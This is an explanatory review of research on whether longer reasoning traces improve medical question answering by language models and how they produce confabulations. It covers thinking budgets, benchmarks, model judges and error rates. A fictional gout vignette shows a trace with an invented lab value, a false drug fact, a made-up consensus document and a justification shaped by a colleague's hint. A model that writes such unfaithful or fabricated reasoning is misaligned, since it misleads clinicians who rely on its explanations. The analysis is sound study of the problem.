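# Longer reasoning chains and confabulation in medical question answering

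## What do "longer reasoning" and "confabulation" mean in medical question answering?

Medical question answering is the task of answering questions about diseases, drugs and patients, most of them from licensing or specialty exams. It has become the usual way to measure the medical ability of large language models. Since 2024, when OpenAI's o1 model made the practice popular, developers have had models write out long reasoning before they answer. This brought large gains in mathematics. Researchers disagree about its effect in medicine, where an answer often depends on a remembered fact and where writing more gives a model more chances to write something untrue, such as a blood result that nobody measured or a drug effect that does not exist. Much of the experimental evidence comes from open models of 2024 and 2025, because anyone can run them, read their reasoning, and shorten or prolong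 it.

### How a model comes to write a longer trace

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each token based on all the preceding text, including the question and what it has already written. The text between the question and the final answer is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. If the model writes "potassium is low" in its trace, those words become part of the input for the rest of the trace and the answer, whether or not the patient's potassium is actually low.

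An ordinary instruction-following model will write a trace if the prompt asks for one, typically with a phrase such as "let's think step by step". Developers train a reasoning model to write one without being asked. They use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples, or reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that end in a correct answer, or both. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) used supervised fine-tuning in *m1*. They took about 37,000 medical questions that two general models had failed, had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 write a trace and an answer for each, and kept the roughly 23,000 cases in which the answer matched the key. They then trained Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, on sequences of question, reasoning and answer. They call the remaining reasoning verified, but they filtered only on the final answer, so a trace with a false step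 and a correct answer would have passed into the training set.

Test-time scaling means using more computation when a model answers, without changing its weights. The simplest way to control it is a thinking budget, the maximum number of tokens a model may use in its reasoning trace. Many models never reach that maximum. In *Model and Task-Aware Test-Time Scaling Strategies for Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2026), researchers at Yonsei University found that models without reasoning training wrote roughly 500 to 1,000 tokens regardless of the budget. Most of the reasoning models used more tokens as the budget rose, though one medical reasoning model, HuatuoGPT-o1, still wrote short traces.

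Budget forcing, introduced by Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) in *s1*, directly controls the length of a reasoning trace. To shorten a trace, they insert the marker that ends the thinking stage, so the model has to answer from its reasoning so far. To lengthen one, they suppress that marker when the model produces it and append the word "Wait". In their example, a model counting the letter r in "raspberry" gets two and produces the end marker. After "Wait" replaces the marker, the model recounts and corrects its answer to three. "Wait" adds no information, but it works here because the question contains everything the model needs. A medical question may depend on a fact that isn't in the question.

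Studies also differ in how they handle a model that finishes reasoning before it reaches its token budget. Huang and colleagues describe making the model continue until it has used the full budget, whereas the Yonsei researchers let it stop. An "8,000-token budget" can therefore mean 8,000 tokens of thinking in one experiment and 600 in another.

All of this is sequential scaling: each stretch of reasoning builds on the one before. Parallel scaling has the model answer the same question several times independently and then combines the answers, most simply by majority vote. The Yonsei researchers used a variant that favours brevity. Each candidate answer *a* gets the score

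score(*a*) = *n* / log(*L*),

where *n* is the number of samples that chose it and *L* is their average length. Suppose six samples averaging 3,000 tokens choose D and five averaging 400 tokens choose B. With natural logarithms D scores 0.75 and B scores 0.83, so B wins with fewer votes. The rule has a view about long reasoning built into it, which matters when someone cites its results as evidence on whether long reasoning helps.

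### Three comparisons under one name

"Longer reasoning helps" can summarise three different experiments. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran all three in *Medmarks* while testing 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks, so their study illustrates the differences between them.

A clean way to compare a model's answers with and without reasoning is to change only the prompt. When Huang and colleagues asked the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to reason step by step, its average score across their test sets rose from 51.3% to 53.4%, while the 32-billion-parameter version rose from 60.7% to 61.0%. Warner and colleagues instead compared reasoning models with instruction-tuned models from the same families. The reasoning models usually did better, but in the Ministral family they did worse on almost every dataset. These paired models also differ in training, so the gaps between them do not isolate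 the effect of the reasoning trace.

Another experiment varies the reasoning budget while keeping the model's weights and the questions the same. OpenAI's open gpt-oss models can be set to low, medium or high reasoning effort, and a higher setting tends to produce more reasoning tokens. Warner and colleagues found that more effort improved these models' results on nearly every dataset. The exceptions were PubMedQA and a test built around the option "none of the above".

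In the remaining comparison, researchers don't control how much a model writes. They sort its traces by length and check which ones ended in a correct answer. Most models in *Medmarks* wrote more on the questions they got wrong. But the questions differ along with the lengths, and a hard question could plausibly cause both the long trace and the error. The gpt-oss models wrote longer traces when they answered incorrectly, even though raising their reasoning effort improved their scores.

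Researchers use "overthinking" for two different findings. Huang and colleagues use it for a fall in accuracy beyond a budget of about 4,000 tokens, and Warner and colleagues use it for long reasoning traces on questions the model got wrong. The term fits the first finding better, because it is the only one in which accuracy falls as reasoning continues on the same questions.

### What the benchmarks score

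Five test sets recur in this literature.

- MedQA consists of questions that Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, took from professional board exams, 12,723 of them in English. Studies commonly test on 1,273 questions in the style of the US licensing exam.
- MedMCQA has 194,000 multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams in 21 subjects, as *MedMCQA* (2022) describes.
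- PubMedQA, by Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019), in *PubMedQA*, poses a research question, supplies the abstract of a relevant paper without its conclusion, and asks for yes, no or maybe. Experts labelled 1,000 of its questions.
- MedXpertQA is deliberately hard. Zuo, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *MedXpertQA*, drew on exams that include those of 17 specialty boards, threw out questions that models or people found easy, and had licensed physicians review the rest. Its text portion has 2,450 questions with ten options each.
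- MedCalc-Bench, from Khandekar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *MedCalc-Bench*, pairs 1,047 patient notes with requests to compute a clinical value, using one of 55 calculators. Laboratory, physical and dosage values count as correct within 5%; risk scores and dates must match exactly.

Scores from the original MedCalc-Bench may be unreliable. Later audits found many of its labels wrong, ambiguous or impossible to compute, according to *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026), which uses a corrected release.

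Across the models in *Medmarks*, the mean score was 78% on MedQA, 66% on MedMCQA, 44% on MedCalc-Bench and 24% on MedXpertQA, where blind guessing earns 10%. The tasks also differ. PubMedQA gives the model the evidence, while the exam questions rely much more on recall. MedCalc-Bench requires a remembered formula, the right numbers from the note and correct arithmetic. Khandekar and colleagues report that writing out the steps raised GPT-4's score on MedCalc-Bench from 20.8% to 37.9% in 2024.

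None of these scores covers the reasoning trace. A multiple-choice grader compares the model's chosen option with the key, and the one in *Medmarks* first strips out any leftover thinking text. A false step therefore lowers the score only if it changes the model's choice, which sometimes happens. *From Small to Large* (2026) shows how a small and a large Qwen model explain the same MedMCQA question. The two explanations are equally fluent and equally long, but they differ on a single anatomical fact that decides the answer.

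Models often give unsound reasons for correct medical answers. In *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) gave four open models questions from the Spanish residency exam and asked for a one-sentence reason for accepting or rejecting each option. Depending on the model, 13% to 38% of the correct answers came with an unsound reason for rejecting at least one wrong option. In one question, an ex-smoker with chronic lung disease has newly clubbed fingertips, and the right answer is lung cancer. MedGemma-27B chose it, but rejected pulmonary fibrosis because it does not usually cause clubbing, when in fact it is a classic cause. The models ran with any thinking mode off, so these were short explanations rather than long traces, but the problem also occurs in reasoning traces. The survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) cites a rheumatoid arthritis study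 in which a model reached 95% diagnostic accuracy, while experts found clinically incorrect steps in about 68% of its traces.

### Four kinds of confabulation

Confabulation is invented content that a model presents as fact. "Hallucination" is the more common word and is usually used more loosely. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) applies it to any misleading medical content. When judging a reasoning trace, it helps to separate four things: an invented patient finding or laboratory value, a false medical fact, an invented source, and a justification made up for an answer already chosen. The following fictional vignette shows all four at once.

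> A 58-year-old man has had a red, swollen, very painful right big toe for two days. He takes hydrochlorothiazide, a thiazide diuretic, for high blood pressure. His temperature is 37.1 °C. The options are (A) septic arthritis, (B) gout, (C) osteoarthritis and (D) stress fracture. The question ends with a note that a senior colleague favours B. The model's trace reads: "His serum uric acid of 9.8 mg/dL is well above normal. Thiazides lower uric acid, so his tablets are not the cause. The 2022 Lisbon Consensus on Crystal Arthritis accepts the diagnosis on these grounds. I choose B because sudden onset in the big toe fits gout best."

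The answer is right and would be marked correct on a benchmark. But the case contains no blood test, so the uric acid value is an invented finding, which anyone can check by rereading the question. The claim about thiazides is a false medical fact. They raise uric acid, and recognizing the error takes medical knowledge or a pharmacology text. The Lisbon Consensus is an invented source that exists only in this vignette. A search for the document would show that it isn't real, even if the advice attributed to it were sensible.

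The last sentence of the trace is harder to judge because sudden onset in the big toe does suggest gout. But suppose the same model receives the same case with the colleague favouring A, and now answers A with an equally clinical-sounding reason. Then the colleague's opinion determined the answer, and the toe was a justification found afterwards. The trace lacks what is usually called faithfulness, the degree to which a trace reflects what determined the answer. Detecting this requires a second run with an altered prompt, because reading the trace cannot reveal it.

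### Counting it

Other methods are meant to approximate physician review, in which a doctor compares the trace with the case and marks what is invented or wrong. This is slow, so samples are small, and a reviewer may not look up every citation. A doctor who reads line by line can also miss errors. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that each medical statement can remain plausible after an earlier decision has sent the reasoning towards a wrong diagnosis. Experts also sometimes disagree with the official answer. Of the 123 Spanish exam questions with detailed physician commentary, Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues had to drop 15 because the physician's answer differed from the key.

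To check answers at scale, researchers use another language model as the judge. In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) built a detector out of several models, with separate checkers for seven categories of error. These include false facts, fabricated citations, faulty reasoning and fabricated context. They also include unsafe advice and failure to follow instructions, so the "hallucination rate" covers more than confabulation. The detector was right on 81.9% of 260 test cases. Agreement with physicians depended heavily on which models served as the judge. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the version built on GPT models scored 0.638 and one built on Claude models scored 0.369.

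An imperfect judge distorts the count in a predictable way. If it flags one clean answer in five, it will report a 20% rate for a model that never errs. Pan and colleagues correct for this with the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Sensitivity is the share of real errors that the judge catches, and specificity is the share of clean answers that it does not flag. Correcting for a sensitivity of about 0.83 and a specificity of about 0.80 changes a measured error rate of 70% to about 79%, and a measured 20% to zero. The correction is reliable only if the judge performs on new models' answers as it did on the test cases.

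The Spanish figure of 13% to 38% also relies on a model judge, and no physician has checked its grading. The judge compared each reason with a physician's commentary and could mark it wrong for being vague, irrelevant or false. It also made mistakes with negatives. One option stated that heavy protein loss in the urine was unlikely. The models rejected it because such loss is likely, which was also the physician's reason, but the judge marked three of their four reasons wrong. The true share of correct answers given for false reasons is probably lower than reported, though the clubbing example is a genuine case.

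A third method checks each statement against textbooks or other references. It is suited to catching false medical facts, but it can't verify the uric acid value in the vignette because textbooks have no record of this patient. References also go out of date.

Error rates depend on whether errors are counted per step or per trace. *Reasoning4Sciences* reports that in most leading models about 90% of reasoning steps agree with established medical knowledge, while the arthritis study found flaws in 68% of traces. These figures come from different studies, but they are compatible. If each step has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a ten-step trace has a 65% chance of containing at least one error, and a thirty-step trace has a 96% chance. The share of traces with an error will therefore rise with length even if the model is no less accurate at any given step.

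## Does a larger thinking budget make medical answers more accurate?

A larger thinking budget usually makes medical answers more accurate for models trained to reason. Much of the benefit comes from the first few hundred tokens. Beyond that, extra thinking still helps some models on hard exam questions and calculations, but it does little on easy questions and often fails to help on questions about images. These results concern only the accuracy of the final answer, not whether the reasoning is sound.

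### The 4,000-token ceiling

Huang and colleagues claim, based on their m1 models, that medical reasoning has an optimal length of about 4,000 tokens. They narrowed a pool of about 196,000 questions, 93% of them from MedMCQA, to the 23,000 training examples already described. From these they drew a smaller set of 1,000, balanced by specialty and source. They trained the 7-billion-parameter (7B) version of Qwen2.5 on each set, and the 32B version only on the smaller one.

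With a step-by-step prompt, the original 7B model averaged 53.4% across the test sets. Training raised this to 57.8% with 1,000 examples and 60.3% with 23,000. Training the 32B model on 1,000 examples raised its average from 61.0% to 68.2% and its MedXpertQA score from 14.6% to 25.5%. Because training also changed the weights, these gains can't be attributed to the thinking budget alone. Huang and colleagues tested the budget separately by keeping each trained model fixed and raising its token allowance. Accuracy rose for all three models, with the 32B model ahead on most test sets.

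According to the paper's abstract, performance "may degrade due to overthinking" past 4,000 tokens, and the introduction also reports that accuracy declines. In the results section, however, the improvements only "begin to saturate". The difference matters in practice because a budget above 4,000 tokens wastes money if accuracy levels off, but also produces fewer correct answers if accuracy falls. The plots don't show which happens, because their trend lines are straight and so can't show a change in slope.

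Huang and colleagues describe making the models use the whole thinking budget. If so, the plateau isn't explained by models stopping before they reached the budget, and the tokens past the natural stopping point come from a model that had already finished. In a separate test, they found that prompting a model to continue with "Wait" brought little improvement.

The training data also make an early ceiling likely, so the ceiling may result from the training set rather than from medicine. Most of the traces used to train m1 were around 1,000 tokens long, and few ran past 3,000. At a budget of 8,000 tokens, m1 has to produce traces longer than almost all of those. By contrast, the 1,000 examples used to train s1, the model that introduced budget forcing, ran from about 2,500 to more than 15,000 tokens.

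Results from outside medicine support this in part. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested R1-32B, a model from the DeepSeek-R1 family, on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Accuracy rose from 41.4% at 2,000 tokens to 55.6% at 10,000, then fell to 53.1% at 16,000. On competition mathematics, R1-32B started losing more correct answers than it gained at about 7,000 tokens, and s1-32B did so at about 5,000. The turning point therefore depends on the model, but the length of the training traces alone doesn't explain it, since s1-32B learned from long traces and still turned earlier than R1-32B.

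Retraining the same Qwen models on longer medical traces would directly test whether the peak moves, but Huang and colleagues didn't do this. Until someone does, it is safest to read the 4,000-token figure as describing m1 under their procedure.

### What the first few hundred tokens do

In *Exploring Efficiency Frontiers of Thinking Budget in Medical Reasoning*, Bi, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested mostly short thinking budgets. They compared no thinking, five budgets from 64 to 1,024 tokens, and unlimited thinking in six versions of Qwen3 (1.7B to 235B) and five of DeepSeek-R1 (1.5B to 70B). The multiple-choice questions came in 15 sets of 200. Seven specialties each had a routine ("attending physician") set and a hard ("chief physician") set, and the remaining set was based on a kidney disease journal.

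Bi and colleagues report that thinking raised accuracy by 15 to 20 percentage points for smaller models and by 5 to 10 for larger ones. Most models improved quickly up to 256 tokens and little after 512. Neurology and gastroenterology questions needed longer reasoning traces than cardiovascular or respiratory ones. The differences between specialties are less certain than the overall pattern, because a five-point gain on a set of 200 questions is ten more correct answers.

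One case shows how extra tokens can help. A woman has had worsening nerve damage in her limbs for eight months. Doctors found her diabetes only two months ago, and her blood also contains an abnormal antibody protein. Diabetes commonly damages nerves, but the abnormal protein is the better answer here because the damage began six months before the diabetes diagnosis. With no limit on its thinking, Qwen3-235B alternated between the two explanations for well over 2,000 words before it took the dates into account and chose correctly. Rereading helps with this kind of problem because the question contains the deciding clue.

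However, the same model also chose the correct option with no thinking. With 256 thinking tokens it named four options, with 512 it named three, and with 1,024 it chose only the correct one again.

Answers that list several options also complicate the main result. The questions in the published cases have one correct option, but models with little or no thinking often listed more. On a question about a stroke-risk score, Qwen3-1.7B named all six options without thinking and only the correct one with a thinking budget of 512 tokens or more. Bi and colleagues don't say explicitly whether they marked such answers wrong. If they did, part of the gain, though real, comes from the model choosing a single option rather than from better medical reasoning.

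Bi and colleagues also set the thinking budget differently for the two model families. Qwen3 has a built-in setting for it, but DeepSeek-R1 does not, so they let each R1 model write a complete reasoning trace, cut it off after 64, 128 or more tokens, and had the model answer from what remained. For the no-thinking condition, they deleted the whole trace.

Cutting finished traces to different lengths gives every budget for a given question the same opening, so the comparison measures what the later tokens add. But the first 128 tokens of a 2,000-token trace may do little more than restate the case, and a model generating a short trace from the start would use them differently. The method can therefore underestimate accuracy on small budgets and exaggerate the gain from larger ones. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that a cut may interrupt the argument and cause such an underestimate.

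### A formula that does not fit its own data

Bi and colleagues summarise their results in an equation:

accuracy = α ln(*T* + 1) + β ln(*M*) + γ,

where *T* is the thinking budget in tokens, *M* is the model's size in billions of parameters, and γ depends on the difficulty of the questions. They give α as about 0.08 and β as about 0.12. The logarithm has roughly the right shape, since it makes each additional token worth less than the one before. At a budget of 31 tokens, one more token is worth eight times as much as at 255.

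The formula predicts much larger gains than the paper reports. Going from no thinking to 1,024 tokens should add 0.08 × ln(1,025), or about 55 percentage points, but the largest typical gain the paper reports is 20. For small models, the paper gives a steeper α of 0.095, which predicts a gain of 66 points. The size term also overestimates the difference between models. It puts Qwen3-235B 59 points ahead of Qwen3-1.7B, but on the hard cardiovascular questions the two models scored 62.5% and 45%, a gap of 17.5 points.

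The paper's calculations use natural logarithms, but even with base 10, the 55 points would fall only to 24, still above the reported range. For gains of 5 to 20 points over the same range of thinking budgets, α would have to be between about 0.007 and 0.03.

The equation also adds 5.5 points for every doubling of the budget, even from 512 to 1,024 tokens, where Bi and colleagues found little improvement. Their measured accuracies are still informative, but the equation isn't suitable for choosing a budget.

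### Harder questions reward longer traces

*Model and Task-Aware Test-Time Scaling Strategies for Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, a Yonsei study, tested nine series of open language models, from 3B to 120B parameters, on more than 5,500 text questions. Of its five benchmarks, it rated PubMedQA as easy, MedQA and MedBullets (308 questions in the style of the US licensing exam) as intermediate, and MedXpertQA and MedCalc-Bench as difficult.

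Models without reasoning training gained almost nothing from a larger budget, because they stopped writing long before they reached the limit. Most reasoning models also gained little or nothing on PubMedQA. On MedXpertQA, however, the gpt-oss models, the Qwen3 thinking models and the larger DeepSeek-R1 models wrote more as the budget rose, and they scored higher. m1-32B also scored higher, overtaking models with more parameters.

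HuatuoGPT-o1, the medical reasoning model that writes short traces, scored well but improved little with a larger budget. The Yonsei researchers attribute the contrast with m1 to training data, since HuatuoGPT-o1 learned from GPT-4o's traces and m1 from DeepSeek-R1's. If they are right, a model's ability to use a long budget is partly learned from the model that produced its training traces, which fits the doubts about m1's ceiling.

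PubMedQA was also one of the exceptions when Warner and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of the gpt-oss models. The agreement between the two studies makes the result more credible, but its cause is unclear. PubMedQA is easier than the exam sets, and it also supplies the evidence for each question. Long reasoning may not help because the questions are easy, or because the  model only has to find the conclusion in a text.

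On MedCalc-Bench, larger thinking budgets improved accuracy, and general-purpose models mostly beat medical ones. Both results would be expected if clinical calculations behave like maths problems, where writing out the steps helps. Thinking also helped with the ABCD stroke-risk question in Bi and colleagues' cases, where Qwen3-235B gave a total of 6 points without thinking but reached the correct total of 4 with 128 thinking tokens.

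The Yonsei researchers present most of these results as curves, so the direction of each effect is clearer than its size. They also ran models with 70 billion or more parameters in a compressed 4-bit form, which may have reduced the accuracy of some of the largest ones.

### Do large or small models gain more?

Bi and colleagues found that small models gain most from thinking, but Huang and colleagues found that their 32B model benefited more than their 7B models. The Yonsei researchers also found that larger versions of the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 thinking models made better use of extra budget. The 7B and 8B versions of DeepSeek-R1 even did worse than other general-purpose models of their size.

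The studies conflict less than they appear to, because they test different ranges of thinking budgets. Bi and colleagues start from no thinking, and most of the accuracy gain they report comes within the first 512 tokens. Huang and colleagues test their models with up to several thousand tokens.

In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the step-by-step prompt alone added 2.1 points for the original 7B model and only 0.3 for the 32B. Training on the same 1,000 long traces added another 4.3 points for the 7B model and 7.3 for the 32B. Small models seem to gain more than large ones from reasoning step by step, but less from learning to reason at length. This is an inference from separate experiments, and the second comparison doesn't separate the effect of training from that of longer reasoning, but the pattern fits all three studies.

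The benefit of thinking also depends on how many errors a model has left to correct. Qwen3-235B reached 88.5% on the easiest set that Bi and colleagues used, which left little room for improvement, whereas even strong open models still miss many questions on MedXpertQA. A study that chooses easy questions can therefore make small models appear to benefit most. Huang and colleagues add that size helps on hard questions because a larger model has more medical knowledge to draw on as it reasons.

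### Several short traces or one long one

The Yonsei researchers also compared sequential with parallel scaling, using HuatuoGPT-o1-7B and m1-7B. In the sequential version, the model answered within 512 tokens and then revised its answer repeatedly, each time after the word "wait". In the parallel version, they chose among the model's answers using the vote that favours short answers. They measured accuracy and coverage, the share of questions for which the correct answer appeared anywhere in the model's outputs.

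On PubMedQA, repeated revision lowered the accuracy of both models, and parallel sampling did better. With revision, m1's coverage rose, meaning that it reached the right answer at some point on more questions, but its final answer was correct less often.

The ranking of strategies changed on harder tasks, at least for m1. On MedQA and MedBullets, m1 did best when half the budget went to revision and half to independent samples, though raising the token budget worked about as well. On MedXpertQA, it did best with revision alone. HuatuoGPT-o1 gained little from revision on the intermediate sets and performed about the same under every strategy on MedXpertQA. For calculations, both models did best with a single uninterrupted trace and a large budget. Breaking a calculation into 512-token rounds may interrupt it before the model has all the values it needs.

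Both models have only 7 billion parameters, so these rankings may not hold for larger ones. Parallel sampling has a practical advantage regardless of accuracy, because the samples can run at the same time, while each revision has to wait for the previous one.

Byun, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Clinical Decision Making*, report the strongest results for the parallel approach. They sampled several answers from large reasoning models, on both text questions and medical images, and combined them by majority vote. Voting consistently beat a single answer, by 30 percentage points in the best case. *AnesSuite* (2025) also found that the accuracy of Morpheus, a 7B model, kept improving on anaesthesiology questions as the number of samples grew.

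Voting amplifies whatever the model already tends to answer, so it raises accuracy when the model usually but not always gets a question right, and lowers it when the model usually gets the question wrong. Suppose a question has two options. If the model picks the right one 60% of the time, the majority of five samples will be right 68% of the time. If the model picks the right one only 40% of the time, the majority will be right 32% of the time. Byun and colleagues derive scaling laws for how accuracy changes with the number of samples, along with conditions under which the gain is reliable.

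Voting does not lengthen any individual reasoning trace. Gains from voting show that extra computation can help in medicine, but they are not evidence that longer reasoning helps.

### Effort settings in commercial models

The studies above rely mainly on open models. Commercial models often have an effort setting instead of an exact budget. Few studies vary this setting on medical questions, and those that do are narrow.

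*Performance of GPT-5 Frontier Models in Ophthalmology Question Answering* (2025) tested three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5 on ophthalmology questions. Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) built *MedMisBench* to study misleading information. They collected 10,932 questions from five medical and general question sets and first ran them unaltered. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 148 tasks that involve auditing electronic health records.

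| Study | Model | Effort settings | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Performance of GPT-5 Frontier Models in Ophthalmology Question Answering* | GPT-5 | low, medium, high | 95.0%, 95.4%, 96.5% |
| | GPT-5-mini | low, medium, high | 92.7%, 94.2%, 94.2% |
| | GPT-5-nano | low, medium, high | 77.3%, 82.3%, 83.1% |
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | none, medium | 74.9%, 81.3% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | minimal, medium | 71.0%, 77.6% |
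| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | low, high | 83.1%, 83.5% |
| *CliniCARE-Bench* | Claude Opus 4.8 | low, medium, high | 71.6%, 72.3%, 72.3% |

The gains were largest when models started from no or minimal reasoning. GPT-5.4 gained 6.4 points when it went from no reasoning to medium effort, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 6.6 from minimal to medium. With nearly 11,000 questions, differences of that size are unlikely to be due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro started from low effort and gained only 0.4 points.

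In ophthalmology, GPT-5 gained 1.5 points from low to high effort, while using about six times as many reasoning tokens and raising the cost per question from 0.2 to 1.2 US cents. GPT-5-nano, the smallest of the three, gained five points from low to medium effort and less than one from medium to high. This again looks like the pattern in Bi and colleagues' data, though again a model at 95% has little room to improve.

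The gain on health-record tasks is even smaller. Accuracy rose from 71.6% to 72.3%, or one extra task out of 148, while token use rose by 72%. *CliniCARE-Bench* attributes this to other difficulties, namely retrieving the right records and telling similar labels apart. That explanation is plausible for this kind of work, but a test of 148 tasks could easily miss a true gain of a few points.

The first increase in reasoning also helped most in a test outside medicine. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) tested three GPT-5.6 models on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. Going from no reasoning to low effort raised scores by 8.6 to 17.8 points, and going from low effort to the highest setting tested raised them by another 2.1 to 8.2. The model that scored lowest without reasoning gained the most in both steps.

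Open models with an effort setting also gain little near the top of its range. In Warner and colleagues' ranking, gpt-oss-120B's average win rate against the other models rose only from 0.577 at medium effort to 0.587 at high. Extra reasoning may do even less for writing. In *When Reasoning Hurts* (2026), a study of clinical notes rather than question answering, switching on reasoning made GPT-5.4 use many more tokens without a matching gain in its quality score.

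None of this evidence tests the 4,000-token ceiling. Even at high effort, GPT-5 averaged only about 1,100 reasoning tokens on the eye questions. Token counts are also hard to compare across models. Warner and colleagues found commercial models to be up to five times as token-efficient as open ones, so GPT-5 may do in 1,000 tokens what takes an open model several thousand.

### Questions about images

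The Yonsei researchers repeated their budget experiment with vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They used 5,000 simple questions from OmniMedVQA and 2,000 hard ones from the image portion of MedXpertQA. Most models wrote no more when the budget rose, and most showed no improvement on the simple questions. On the hard ones, models that used more tokens, such as the Qwen3-VL thinking models and MedGemma-27B, improved somewhat, but by much less than language models had on text.

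Some of that improvement may come from better reasoning about the text rather than the image. One reasoning model, QVQ-72B, scored lower on the easy set than on the hard one, and its outputs on the easy set included statements that it could not see the image. The hard questions contain more text, and the researchers suggest that QVQ could often infer the answer from the text alone.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *M3CoTBench*, compared two prompts rather than two thinking budgets. They assembled 1,079 questions on images from 24 kinds of examination, including X-rays, microscope slides and endoscopy. Each of 18 models answered the questions twice, once when told to give only the final answer and once when told to reason step by step. Accuracy was lower with the step-by-step prompt for 15 models and higher for three.

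That count slightly overstates the harm. Five of the 15 drops were smaller than one percentage point, including those of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On 1,079 questions, differences that small are noise. The other ten drops ranged from 2.0 to 7.9 points. The largest was in Lingshu-7B, a medical model, which fell from 50.0% to 42.1%.

The effect of the step-by-step prompt again depended on training. Accuracy fell by 4.7 and 3.2 points in the two ordinary Qwen3-VL models but rose by 4.5 and 3.5 points in the two thinking versions. However, the thinking versions probably reasoned under both prompts. The larger one took only 1.15 times as long when told to show its steps, whereas the smaller ordinary model took 94 times as long. GPT-5 took 1.1 times as long and often didn't show the steps. For GPT-5 and the thinking versions, the experiment is therefore more a comparison of two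 prompt styles than of reasoning with no reasoning.

After reading through the errors, Jiang and colleagues propose that the decline occurs because a model has to put the image into words before it can reason about it in text, and details can get lost. In one case, the model described the shape of a blood cell's nucleus but neglected the surrounding granules, which identified the cell. The later steps then built on the wrong description. The researchers drew this interpretation from selected cases and did not test it separately, but it would explain why reasoning helps more when the evidence is already text.

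In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), higher reasoning effort barely improved GPT-5's accuracy. The model scored 25% at low effort, 25% at medium and 26% at high, while the average time per case rose from 10 seconds to 66. Radiologists and trainees both scored much higher.

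## Does longer thinking cause errors, or do hard questions draw longer reasoning?

Hard questions draw longer reasoning, which explains at least part of why long reasoning traces so often end in wrong medical answers. Forcing a model to keep reasoning after it has finished can also turn a right answer into a wrong one, though this barely changed overall scores in two medical tests. The large losses come from mathematics, where researchers made small models reason for many times their usual length.

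### Long traces can accompany errors without causing them

Reasoning models tend to write more when a question is hard for them, and that alone can make their wrong answers longer on average than their correct ones. Suppose a model spends 1,000 tokens on each of 80 easy questions and gets 76 right, then spends 4,000 tokens on each of 20 hard questions and gets 10 right. Its correct answers average about 1,350 tokens and its wrong ones about 3,140. The wrong answers are more than twice as long, even though length doesn't affect accuracy in this example.

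This may be why the gpt-oss models in *Medmarks* wrote longer traces on the questions they got wrong, even though a higher effort setting improved their scores.

*Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) describes the same problem in mathematics. Models wrote least on questions they got right in all ten attempts and most on questions they failed every time. The paper does not establish whether the models recognised the harder questions and wrote more in response, or whether the extra writing introduced the errors.

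To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter has to give the same model the same questions and control how long its reasoning is. Otherwise, anything that makes a question difficult for the model can affect both the length of the reasoning and the answer.

### Seven wrong answers from DeepSeek-R1

In *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 100 randomly chosen MedQA questions without setting how long it reasoned. It answered 93 correctly. Its reasoning averaged 3,648 characters for correct answers and 8,118 for wrong ones. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.032), but the average for wrong answers is based on only seven cases.

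A clinician among the authors reviewed the seven errors.

| Question | Correct answer | R1's answer | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn vomiting bile | Abnormal migration of part of the pancreas | Blocked duodenum | The trace chose the correct option, but the final answer gave another |
| Respiratory failure after surgery | Blood clots | Pulmonary hypertension | R1 took changes in the artery wall for the main disease |
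| Sudden loss of blood flow to a leg | Heparin | Surgery to remove the clot | R1 skipped the immediate step |
| Porphyria cutanea tarda, a blistering skin disease | Drawing blood | Hydroxychloroquine | R1 gave too much weight to a normal iron test |
| Properties of the enzyme hexokinase | Low Km, low Vmax | Low Km, high Vmax | R1 wrongly gave hexokinase a higher maximum rate than a related enzyme |
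| Preterm baby with an open duct near the heart | Indomethacin | Surgery | R1 wrongly ruled out the drug because of the baby's age |
| Flushing caused by niacin | Ibuprofen | A different cholesterol drug | R1 replaced the drug instead of treating the side effect |

Moëll and colleagues list overthinking and anchoring (fixing on an early diagnosis) among the recurring faults. But most of the mistakes in the table are false or misapplied medical facts, which a short trace could contain too. The reviewer also knew which answers were wrong, making it easier to see a long trace as overthinking.

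In the vomiting case, R1 reasoned its way to the correct option and then gave a different answer. The paper attributes the error to anchoring on a blocked duodenum, but that doesn't fit reasoning that ended on the correct option.

ChatGPT-4o answered six of the seven questions correctly when the researchers asked it to reason first, so the questions were not hard for every model. But the researchers had chosen them because R1 got them wrong, and R1 might also have answered some correctly on a second attempt.

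Moëll and colleagues suggest 5,000 characters as a practical threshold for trusting an answer, but most answers above that length may be correct. In their data, the lengths of correct answers had a standard deviation of 2,132 characters. If those lengths were roughly normally distributed, about 24 of the 93 correct answers would exceed the threshold, along with at most seven wrong ones.

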